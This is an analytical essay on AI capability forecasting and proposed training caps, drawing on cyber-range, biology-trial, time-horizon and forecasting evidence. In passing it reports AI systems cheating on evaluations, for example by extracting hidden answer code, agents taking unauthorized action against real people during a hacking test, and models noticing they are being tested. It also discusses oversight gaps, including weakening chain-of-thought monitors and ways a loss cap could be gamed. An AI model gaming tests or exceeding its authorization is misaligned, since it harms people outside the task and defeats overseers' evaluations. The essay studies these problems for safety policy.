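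The average number of steps doubled while the implied share of complete runs rose almost sixfold, for the same reason that exact-match scores rise steeply on long answers. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which is a little worse than the calculation suggests, since a model with a 22 per cent chance of finishing would fail all ten only about one time in twelve. Models probably get stuck on some steps that are much harder than others. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

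Ten runs per model are also too few to prove a jump. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and 3 of their 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would give Mythos Preview all three successes about one time in ten. Later results make chance an unlikely explanation, though. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

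The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. The first version, which had the same name and came weeks earlier, never finished it. A developer who keeps training a model after testing it may therefore release a version with abilities that the tests didn't find.

AISI describes the April results as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has ever observed. Anyone tracking the number of completed steps had some warning, though, because the best model in February could already complete half of the attack, about two months before the first complete run. The range is also an easy target because the model starts with network access, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

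### From no successes to nothing but successes

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to find, so a model can succeed only by finding a way in that the designers didn't intend.

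AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, failed every time. The two newer models succeeded in every completed run, GPT-6 Astra in 11 (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth) and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12.

At 95 per cent confidence, eleven successes in a row imply a true success rate above 76 per cent, and a dozen failures in a row imply a rate below 22 per cent. If Sol had about a dozen attempts, the true rate therefore rose from at most 22 per cent to at least 76 per cent, and it may have risen from nearly 0 to nearly 100.

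Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test conditions, several of which made success easier. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no login details. But the models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most, with less to navigate but also fewer ways in. So the result doesn't show that the public version of Astra could break into a real company unnoticed. Still, these conditions can hardly explain why Sol failed and Astra succeeded, unless they differed between the models. AISI itself gives a more plausible reason for caution about that comparison,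 which is that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A network with no planned route has no obvious list of steps to count, so other tests of the same models show intermediate progress better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks graded by difficulty.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds of success |
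|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10 times |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3 times |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench (whole attacks) | 27% | 59% | 4 times |

Sol already completed about one whole attack in four, so Astra's ability was not entirely new. On the Zero Energy range, though, the ability does seem to have arrived abruptly from one OpenAI model to the next. Assuming a dozen attempts, the smallest jump that fits the results is a rise in the success rate from 22 to 76 per cent. That rise multiplies the odds of success by 11, slightly more than the biggest gain in Irregular's results.

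That doesn't establish how sharply the ability depends on scale, because AISI's comparison includes no measure of training compute and OpenAI changes its training methods as well as its scale between models. Scores on the range also stopped measuring progress once a model could solve it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores, but the median time for a success fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

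AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." OpenAI was less surprised. Before releasing Astra, it announced that strong preliminary test results meant it could not rule out the Critical level, the top tier of its risk scale. In hacking, a model reaches that level if it can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support that rating. OpenAI therefore detected the ability before release, but it did so by testing Astra itself, which is consistent with premise 4 of the argument for a cap. A forecast made before the training run would have been evidence against that premise.

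Both Astra models also treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this before in its ranges, and could notice it because it had not planted a route for the models to find. With a planted route, the same models could have scored 100 per cent without doing original research.

### Biology in exams and in the laboratory

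In biology, models' test scores rose early but their practical usefulness lagged behind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave each of them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions turned off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, which together resembled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

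Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference is well within what chance could produce. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the change.

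The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps a larger share of the AI group succeeded. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because a person who drops out early is missing from every later step. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was most clearly ahead in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others.

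AI helped beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI answered over 17 per cent of questions correctly, and those with only the internet about 5 per cent. Hong and colleagues suggest that written advice doesn't convey manual skills well, and that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

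The trial therefore shows that in mid-2025, AI models with high scores on biology exams did not make the laboratory work much easier for beginners. It is weak evidence about December 2026, because models have improved greatly since the trial. It also did not include people with laboratory training, who might get more out of the same answers.

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher one concerns new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Both are the developer's judgements about finished models, not forecasts of the scale at which a model will reach the next threshold.

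### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known trend that people use to forecast AI agents. METR times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, then has each model attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-curve for the chance that a model succeeds on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

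The time horizon $h$ is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 0.7, for example, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person one hour. The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points fall roughly on a straight line, so the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals.

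When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Over 18 months, the older rate gives a sixfold increase and the newer rate almost a twentyfold one. A forecaster who extended the older trend from late 2024 would therefore have underestimated the horizon in spring 2026 by a factor of more than three.

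AISI applies the same method to hacking. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which it shortened to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

One example shows the rough size of that error. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, or more than three years at the November rate and almost two at the February rate. By May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. The comparison exaggerates the speed somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out. The length of the six longest tasks is also uncertain, because AISI had few human timings for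 them. Even so, the error seems too large for those two reasons to explain.

Forecasts of when models will reach a given time horizon can therefore be far off even when the trend is smooth. The method also doesn't estimate how long a model's horizon must be before the model is dangerous, which a regulator would need to know. AISI writes that it cannot tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how the measured ability will carry over to well-defended systems.

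The trend is also getting harder to measure. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's horizon varied greatly depending on how it counted those attempts.

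### Forecasters' records

Forecasts can come from extending a trend line or from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, has several results on AI. Its participants include experts in the subject and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

In a 2022 tournament, participants forecast the best scores that AI would reach by June 2025 on three benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, and QuALITY (questions about long texts). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to what happened. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more. None of the experts' probabilities was low enough to make a single forecast badly wrong, but all three forecasts underestimated progress, as forecasts had in Steinhardt's 2021 contest.

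Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters and other generalists, among other things, when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The typical expert thought this would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, but most did not expect it until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could do it within months of the survey.

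Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and overestimated how well beginners with AI would do in Hong and colleagues' trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast was that 27 per cent of them would complete the core tasks, and superforecasters came closer than biosecurity experts. Hong and colleagues had assumed an even higher figure, 40 per cent, when they planned the trial.

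| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores on three benchmarks by June 2025 | 21 to 44% chance of what happened | happened | expected too little progress |
| AI matches top virologists on a written test | 2030 | early 2025 | about five years too late |
| Beginners with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | five times too high |
| Beginners without AI who complete them | 12% | 6.6% | almost twice too high |
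| Growth of METR's time horizon over 18 months, if the earlier trend continued | 6 times | about 20 times | more than three times too low |

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The second error arose partly because they clearly underestimated how hard the laboratory work is. They expected beginners to do much better than they did, even without AI. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial can't rule out because its range for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

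These records support the modest form of premise 2, that people can't reliably predict when a specific ability will arrive. The errors are large and go in both directions, so a regulator couldn't correct for them by shifting every forecast the same way. The errors are also in dates, and we can't infer from a five-year error in a date how far off the same forecaster would have been about training compute.

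### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a useful comparison because people had named the ability decades in advance and a finished proof is easy to recognize. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes some of the most important, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in computer science depended. On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

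The single release date makes the change look more sudden than it was. OpenAI published all at once what its models had found over some unknown period, so its researchers may have seen gradual progress that looked like a jump to outsiders. An almost complete proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would have been a strong sign of what was coming, but outsiders would not have heard about it.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, almost all of them before 6 October. About 70 per cent thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. So these mathematicians were already revising their expectations before the largest release, but only shortly before. Nobody asked them earlier for numerical forecasts, so we can't calculate the size of their error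 as we can for the biology trial.

The results also changed some forecasts about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gives the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason. The researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation in a debate that Patel published two weeks later.

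Progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in some other abilities, because a computer can check a proof but not a laboratory procedure. But a computer can also check whether a cyberattack succeeded, so if easy checking is why mathematics advanced so quickly, hacking is one of the dangerous abilities most likely to advance as quickly.

### Whether tests would catch the next jump

When forecasts fail, safety depends on tests of the finished model, and these can understate what it can do. AISI calls its results on Zero Energy "a floor, not a ceiling". In a summary of its recent work, AISI reports that letting an agent use more compute changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to improve. AISI also found that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score, as when a model finds the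 answer instead of solving the task, but it can also hide the ability the task was supposed to measure.

Testers sometimes find dangerous behaviour that they weren't looking for. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI found this by reading what the agents had done, and a score for completed tasks would not have revealed it. But the agents had already acted by then, so the discovery gave no advance warning. AISI has since published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an attack that nobody had asked for.

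In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, which had claimed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Evidence withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect.

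METR's reasoning makes the prediction problem more serious. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks an ability, the argument for its safety no longer holds once the model gains that ability, and someone has to notice in time. Reliable safeguards would make a late or mistaken forecast less dangerous. The models reviewed were from July, before AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and before Mythos 5.2.

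In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the higher biology threshold, but doubts that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. The hacking results suggest that the answer depends on whether earlier models could already do part of the task. On The Last Ones, a model was getting halfway through the attack two months before any model finished it. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every attempt in AISI's tests and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every one, so a developer relying on that range for a warning would not have had one until a model could already break in.

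## What the evidence implies for a cap on training

Suppose that a developer's best model has a loss of 0.73, that its next one will reach 0.70, and that a dangerous ability is equally likely to first appear at any loss between 0.73 and 0.43. The next model then has a 10 per cent chance of having the ability. If a reliable forecast instead showed that the ability would first appear between 0.70 and 0.68, the next model would be safe and the one after it would probably be dangerous.

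When we don't know where danger begins, the risk is therefore spread over many training runs. This uncertainty justifies more caution than a forecast that danger is far away, but less than a forecast that it is close. Evidence about scaling can't settle whether a 10 per cent chance is too high, because that depends on how bad the harm would be and how useful the next model is. But the evidence is relevant to whether developers have a workable alternative to stopping, and to how well a cap would work.

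### Sharpness, location, kind and detection

If a dangerous ability grows gradually, developers can keep training and stop before it fully develops. A cap therefore matters most for abilities that appear suddenly, and the evidence on whether abilities do so is mixed. On The Last Ones, a model got halfway through the attack two months before any model finished it, but on Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Developers could make jumps less sudden by taking smaller steps between models, but OpenAI's steps are not small. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732, according to 机器之心. That difference of 0.029 is larger than the entire range in which Pachocki expects new abilities (0.68 to 0.70), so OpenAI could skip the range in one training run.

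The evidence on the scale at which abilities emerge favours small increases over a fixed limit. If fine-tuning forecasts like those of Snell and colleagues worked for dangerous abilities, a developer could make new forecasts before each increase and wouldn't need a permanent cap. But some dangerous tasks may have no examples to fine-tune on, and for those tasks premise 4 is still close to true.

No method predicts which kinds of ability will appear. A cap has an advantage here because it limits abilities that nobody has named as well as the ones people worry about. According to 机器之心, this is one of Pachocki's reasons for basing limits on loss, which can give early warning of abilities that no test yet covers. But it can show only that something new is coming. Waiting won't identify these abilities either, so a cap justified only by concern about them could last forever.

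*RSPs are pauses done right* defends responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises to stop if a model reaches certain abilities before the matching protections are ready. It suggests that measuring any potentially dangerous ability should be enough to get around the problem, because most of them are highly correlated. Models do tend to improve at many things together, but two correlated abilities can still arrive years apart. By mid-2025, models had matched top virologists on a written test but gave beginners in a laboratory little measurable help, so the test result would have been a poor guide to when models could provide that help.

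Problems with detection both support and undermine a cap. If tests miss abilities, developers can't rely on them to decide when to stop. But if tests miss abilities, nobody knows that today's models are safe either, and nobody will be able to show later that it is safe to lift the cap. Zach Stein-Perlman writes in a reply to Manheim that we don't know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe and are unlikely to find out soon.

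### What an error in loss means in time

Developers who set a cap in loss have to estimate the loss at which a dangerous ability begins. Dividing the error in that estimate, $\varepsilon$, by the yearly fall in loss, $r$, converts it into time:

$$t = \frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

Cotra and Denain put $r$ for OpenAI at 0.022 before February 2026 and 0.156 since then. The middle column uses the average since GPT-4.

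| Error in loss | At 0.022 a year | At 0.041 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 weeks |
| 0.02 | 11 months | 6 months | 6.7 weeks |
| 0.06 | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 4.6 months |

The shorter times make dates easier to predict, since an error of 0.02 in loss now makes the date wrong by weeks instead of most of a year, but they also leave less time to react. If developers agreed to stop at 0.68 because they expected a dangerous ability just below that, but the ability actually began at 0.70, they would have eleven months at the earlier rate between reaching the ability and reaching the cap. They would already have a dangerous model, but they would have time to notice and lower the cap before training stronger ones. At the 2026 rate, they would have less than seven weeks, and the laboratory sessions in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight. AISI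 spent five months building Zero Energy, and at the current rate OpenAI's loss would fall by 0.065 in that time.

That rate may not last. If OpenAI was only catching up, as gw suspects, the middle column is probably a better guide to 2027.

The figures also apply only to loss measured on OpenAI's code. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss on its own text fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November. At that rate, an error of 0.02 equals five to six months of decline.

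An error of 0.02 in the loss can correspond to a very large error in compute. In the invented scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. Reducing the loss from 0.70 to 0.68 then takes 3 times the compute if the floor is 0.50, and 10 times if it is 0.60. A regulator who knew to within 0.02 the loss at which models become dangerous could therefore still set a compute cap ten times too high.

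### Three proposed caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a fixed compute limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a much lower one. Pachocki proposes that developers commit to shared limits on loss.

| Proposal | Level | When it would be lifted | What it assumes |
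|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's limit | $10^{27}$ FLOP per training run | When countries agree to lift it | The worst dangers lie above a known amount of compute |
| MIRI agreement | $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for post-training | When AI development can continue without risking catastrophe | Nobody can locate the danger, so the limit must be far below the frontier |
| Pachocki's common limits | Not yet set; he expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 | When developers reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Loss shows roughly where new abilities begin, but not what they are |

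The two compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's proposal would also cap the speed at which a computer may run a model at $10^{20}$ FLOP per second and set safety requirements for smaller systems. But its training limit would hardly affect Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP in a single run, even if nothing else limited its research. In that case, a limit ten times higher might never stop anyone. Governments could lower the limit, but to choose a new one they would need to know roughly how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

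The MIRI limit is a better fit for someone who accepts premise 4. If nobody can tell where danger begins, the only scales with a good safety record are the ones that developers passed long ago. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used 38 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues would also monitor smaller runs, track AI chips, and ban research that advances toward superintelligence, since better algorithms would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the limit. Their proposal therefore depends very little on forecasting, but it depends heavily on political will that they acknowledge doesn't yet exist.

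According to 机器之心, Pachocki also has practical reasons for choosing loss. It sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't top out as exams do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning, a stage that may itself be risky. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to work less well in the next range of loss, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

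Developers could reach this milestone without knowing which abilities appear below 0.70, so the cap would not have to last until somebody had listed every possible ability. Better monitoring would help most against models that act against their developers' wishes, and less against a stolen model that follows a criminal's instructions.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, note that the proposal doesn't specify who would judge whether a company has crossed a limit. Pachocki himself lists four difficulties: comparing companies is hard, evaluators can't tell from a loss figure what to do, gains outside pretraining don't count, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared text for comparing companies.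 They aren't much troubled by the lack of a known danger point either, because they want to slow AI progress now for other reasons, such as poor security and unsolved alignment. So they would support a cap even if researchers could forecast every ability.

### Gains that escape a loss cap

A loss cap doesn't limit post-training. A cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI that matches the best human researchers, which could then build stronger AI despite the cap.

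They reply that this makes a loss cap incomplete but not harmful, and that companies can add other limits once they have agreed to one. That seems reasonable if the cap has no bad side effects, but Kaplan argues that developers who couldn't improve their base models would turn to smaller ones with much heavier reinforcement learning, or slip next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave.

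To support this, Kaplan published the results of an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved well. And the comparison varies the size of the base model, while the worry is about how much reinforcement learning a model gets. A more direct experiment would give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each copy.

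OpenAI has evidence for the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but answers that the models used as monitors also get stronger. The dispute is about which of the two dangers grows faster, and neither company has published measurements that would settle it.

### Better algorithms

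Developers under a compute cap can use a better training method immediately, so their models keep improving while the cap stays the same. Under a loss cap, the same method makes a model at the limit cheaper to train, so more developers can afford one.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how fast this happens in small models. They trained models using various combinations of typical public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or nearly twice as efficient every year.

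At that rate, developers limited to $10^{24}$ FLOP could in less than six years train a model as capable as one that took $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, the amount used for Llama 3, when the limit began. The estimate is rough, because the largest models in the experiment used only $10^{19}$ FLOP and the recipes were public, while frontier developers have better private ones. Most of the gain came from data, so a treaty that banned research into algorithms would miss much of the improvement unless it also covered the collection and filtering of text.

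US laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have the same weakness. They don't cap training, but they treat compute as a guide to danger by using a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP to decide which developers have safety duties. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

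Under both types of cap, unused progress builds up as researchers keep finding improvements that would allow a much stronger model than the limit permits. If a company breaks the agreement, a government relaxes it, or a spy steals the methods, capabilities could rise very quickly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position. Larsen and colleagues reply that a backlog makes things worse overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good. Developers could also lift the limit gradually or keep it permanently.

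The reply is right, but the extra time can be surprisingly short if research continues. Anthropic has announced that it will delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because much of the work that makes the next model stronger continues during the six weeks. A standing cap would do more than delay a single run, but because such work would continue, it would still delay dangerous capabilities by less time than the cap lasted.

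### Gaming the measure

A company could also make its model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since $-\ln 0$ is infinite, so is its loss. The model could still write excellent programs without coming near any cap.

An auditor would notice that trick at once. Kaplan describes subtler methods that would barely affect the final product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, training partly for an objective other than predicting the next token, or letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Some of these are also legitimate research choices, so a rule against them would be hard to write. They cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. But to lower its score on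 a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

The remedies require auditors. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to recover abilities its developer has hidden. Manheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, though a company could easily game it on purpose. That is a much bigger problem for a voluntary loss cap than for an audited one. Compute is easier to check, because an auditor can count chips and hours, but it has become a poor guide to ability.

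### The same argument in 2023

In 2023, an open letter used the argument from unpredictability to ask for a pause in training at the level of GPT-4. Developers kept training, and OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 without a catastrophe. If the argument was wrong then, it's fair to ask why anyone should accept it now.

One answer is that a good outcome is weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of five generations of models had carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance of avoiding one altogether. Another is that the possible harm has grown. GPT-4 could not break into a company's network by itself, but some models of 2026 can, at least in AISI's simulations. The same uncertainty may therefore justify a cap now even if it didn't in 2023.

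Amodei objects that researchers could have done little with the extra time from a pause in 2023. In his view, using the models of that time to learn how to make dangerous AI safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models a gold mine for such research and thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

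His point is only partly convincing as a judgement on 2023, because governments could have used the time to write laws and developers could have improved their security. But the argument for a cap leaves out the condition he identifies, that a cap permanently reduces the risk only if people learn or build something while it is in force. How much they can do in a year depends little on whether anyone can locate the danger.

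### Abilities that existing models may already have

A cap on new training would not address dangerous capabilities that tests missed and people may still discover in existing models, so setting it at today's level assumes that today's level is acceptable. It would also let developers keep improving those models with better post-training, where another advance like o3 could have the same effect as lowering loss by about 0.06.

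Advocates can reply that testers would at least stop falling behind. If developers release a stronger model every few months, testers have to start again each time. Under a cap, they could spend years on the same few base models, and the number of undiscovered abilities in them should gradually shrink. That is a good reason to prefer a cap to continued training, but it doesn't show that the cap should be set at today's level. Someone who takes undiscovered abilities very seriously should prefer a cap below the frontier, like the one in the MIRI agreement.

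Secrecy also makes "today's level" hard to define. Anthropic's strongest internal model scores 186.3 on the company's version of the capability index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scores 179.4. Outsiders who proposed a cap at the level of the best public model would be asking Anthropic to give up a model it already uses.

### Stopping when tests show that a threshold is near

The main alternative is to keep training until tests show that a model is close to a dangerous ability, and then slow down or stop. Developers get the benefits of models that turn out to be harmless, and the limit depends on evidence about particular models. *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that governments and companies will take such limits more seriously because they apply only when a model has abilities that could lead to specific harms.

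For this to work, a sign of the ability has to appear early enough. Let $g$ be the fall in loss between the first sign that tests can pick up and the full ability, $s$ the fall in loss from one model to the next, and $T$ the time it takes to test a model and act on the results. In the worst case, one model stops just short of showing the sign and the next one shows it. By the time the developer reacts, the frontier has moved $s + rT$ past the first sign. The developer stops in time only if

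$$g > s + rT.$$

With OpenAI's latest step of 0.029, the 2026 rate, and two months for testing, the right-hand side is $0.029 + 0.026 = 0.055$. The warning therefore has to begin at least 0.055 above the dangerous loss, nearly three times the width of Pachocki's range. If the developer halts all progress until the results are in, only the second term disappears, though smaller steps between models would reduce the first.

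Nobody has measured $g$ for a dangerous ability, and it surely differs from one ability to another. It also depends on the tests. Counting completed steps in a cyberattack gives a larger $g$ than counting only completed attacks, and $g$ is zero for an ability nobody has thought to test for.

Mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that you can hardly see your own hand. Slowing down to 50 is not enough, he argues: "You need to stop the car!" He is right about fog that thick, but a driver who can see further than the car's stopping distance can safely go on slowly. The same inequality applies to training, so whether to stop or slow down depends on how far in advance tests can detect a dangerous ability. For hacking, developers have sometimes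 had two months' warning and sometimes none.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Governments could block a release, or even an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk.

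He would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait would reduce $r$ by giving evaluators time to test a new model before it speeds up the research. The company could still continue its research with older models, so the second term in the inequality would shrink but not vanish.

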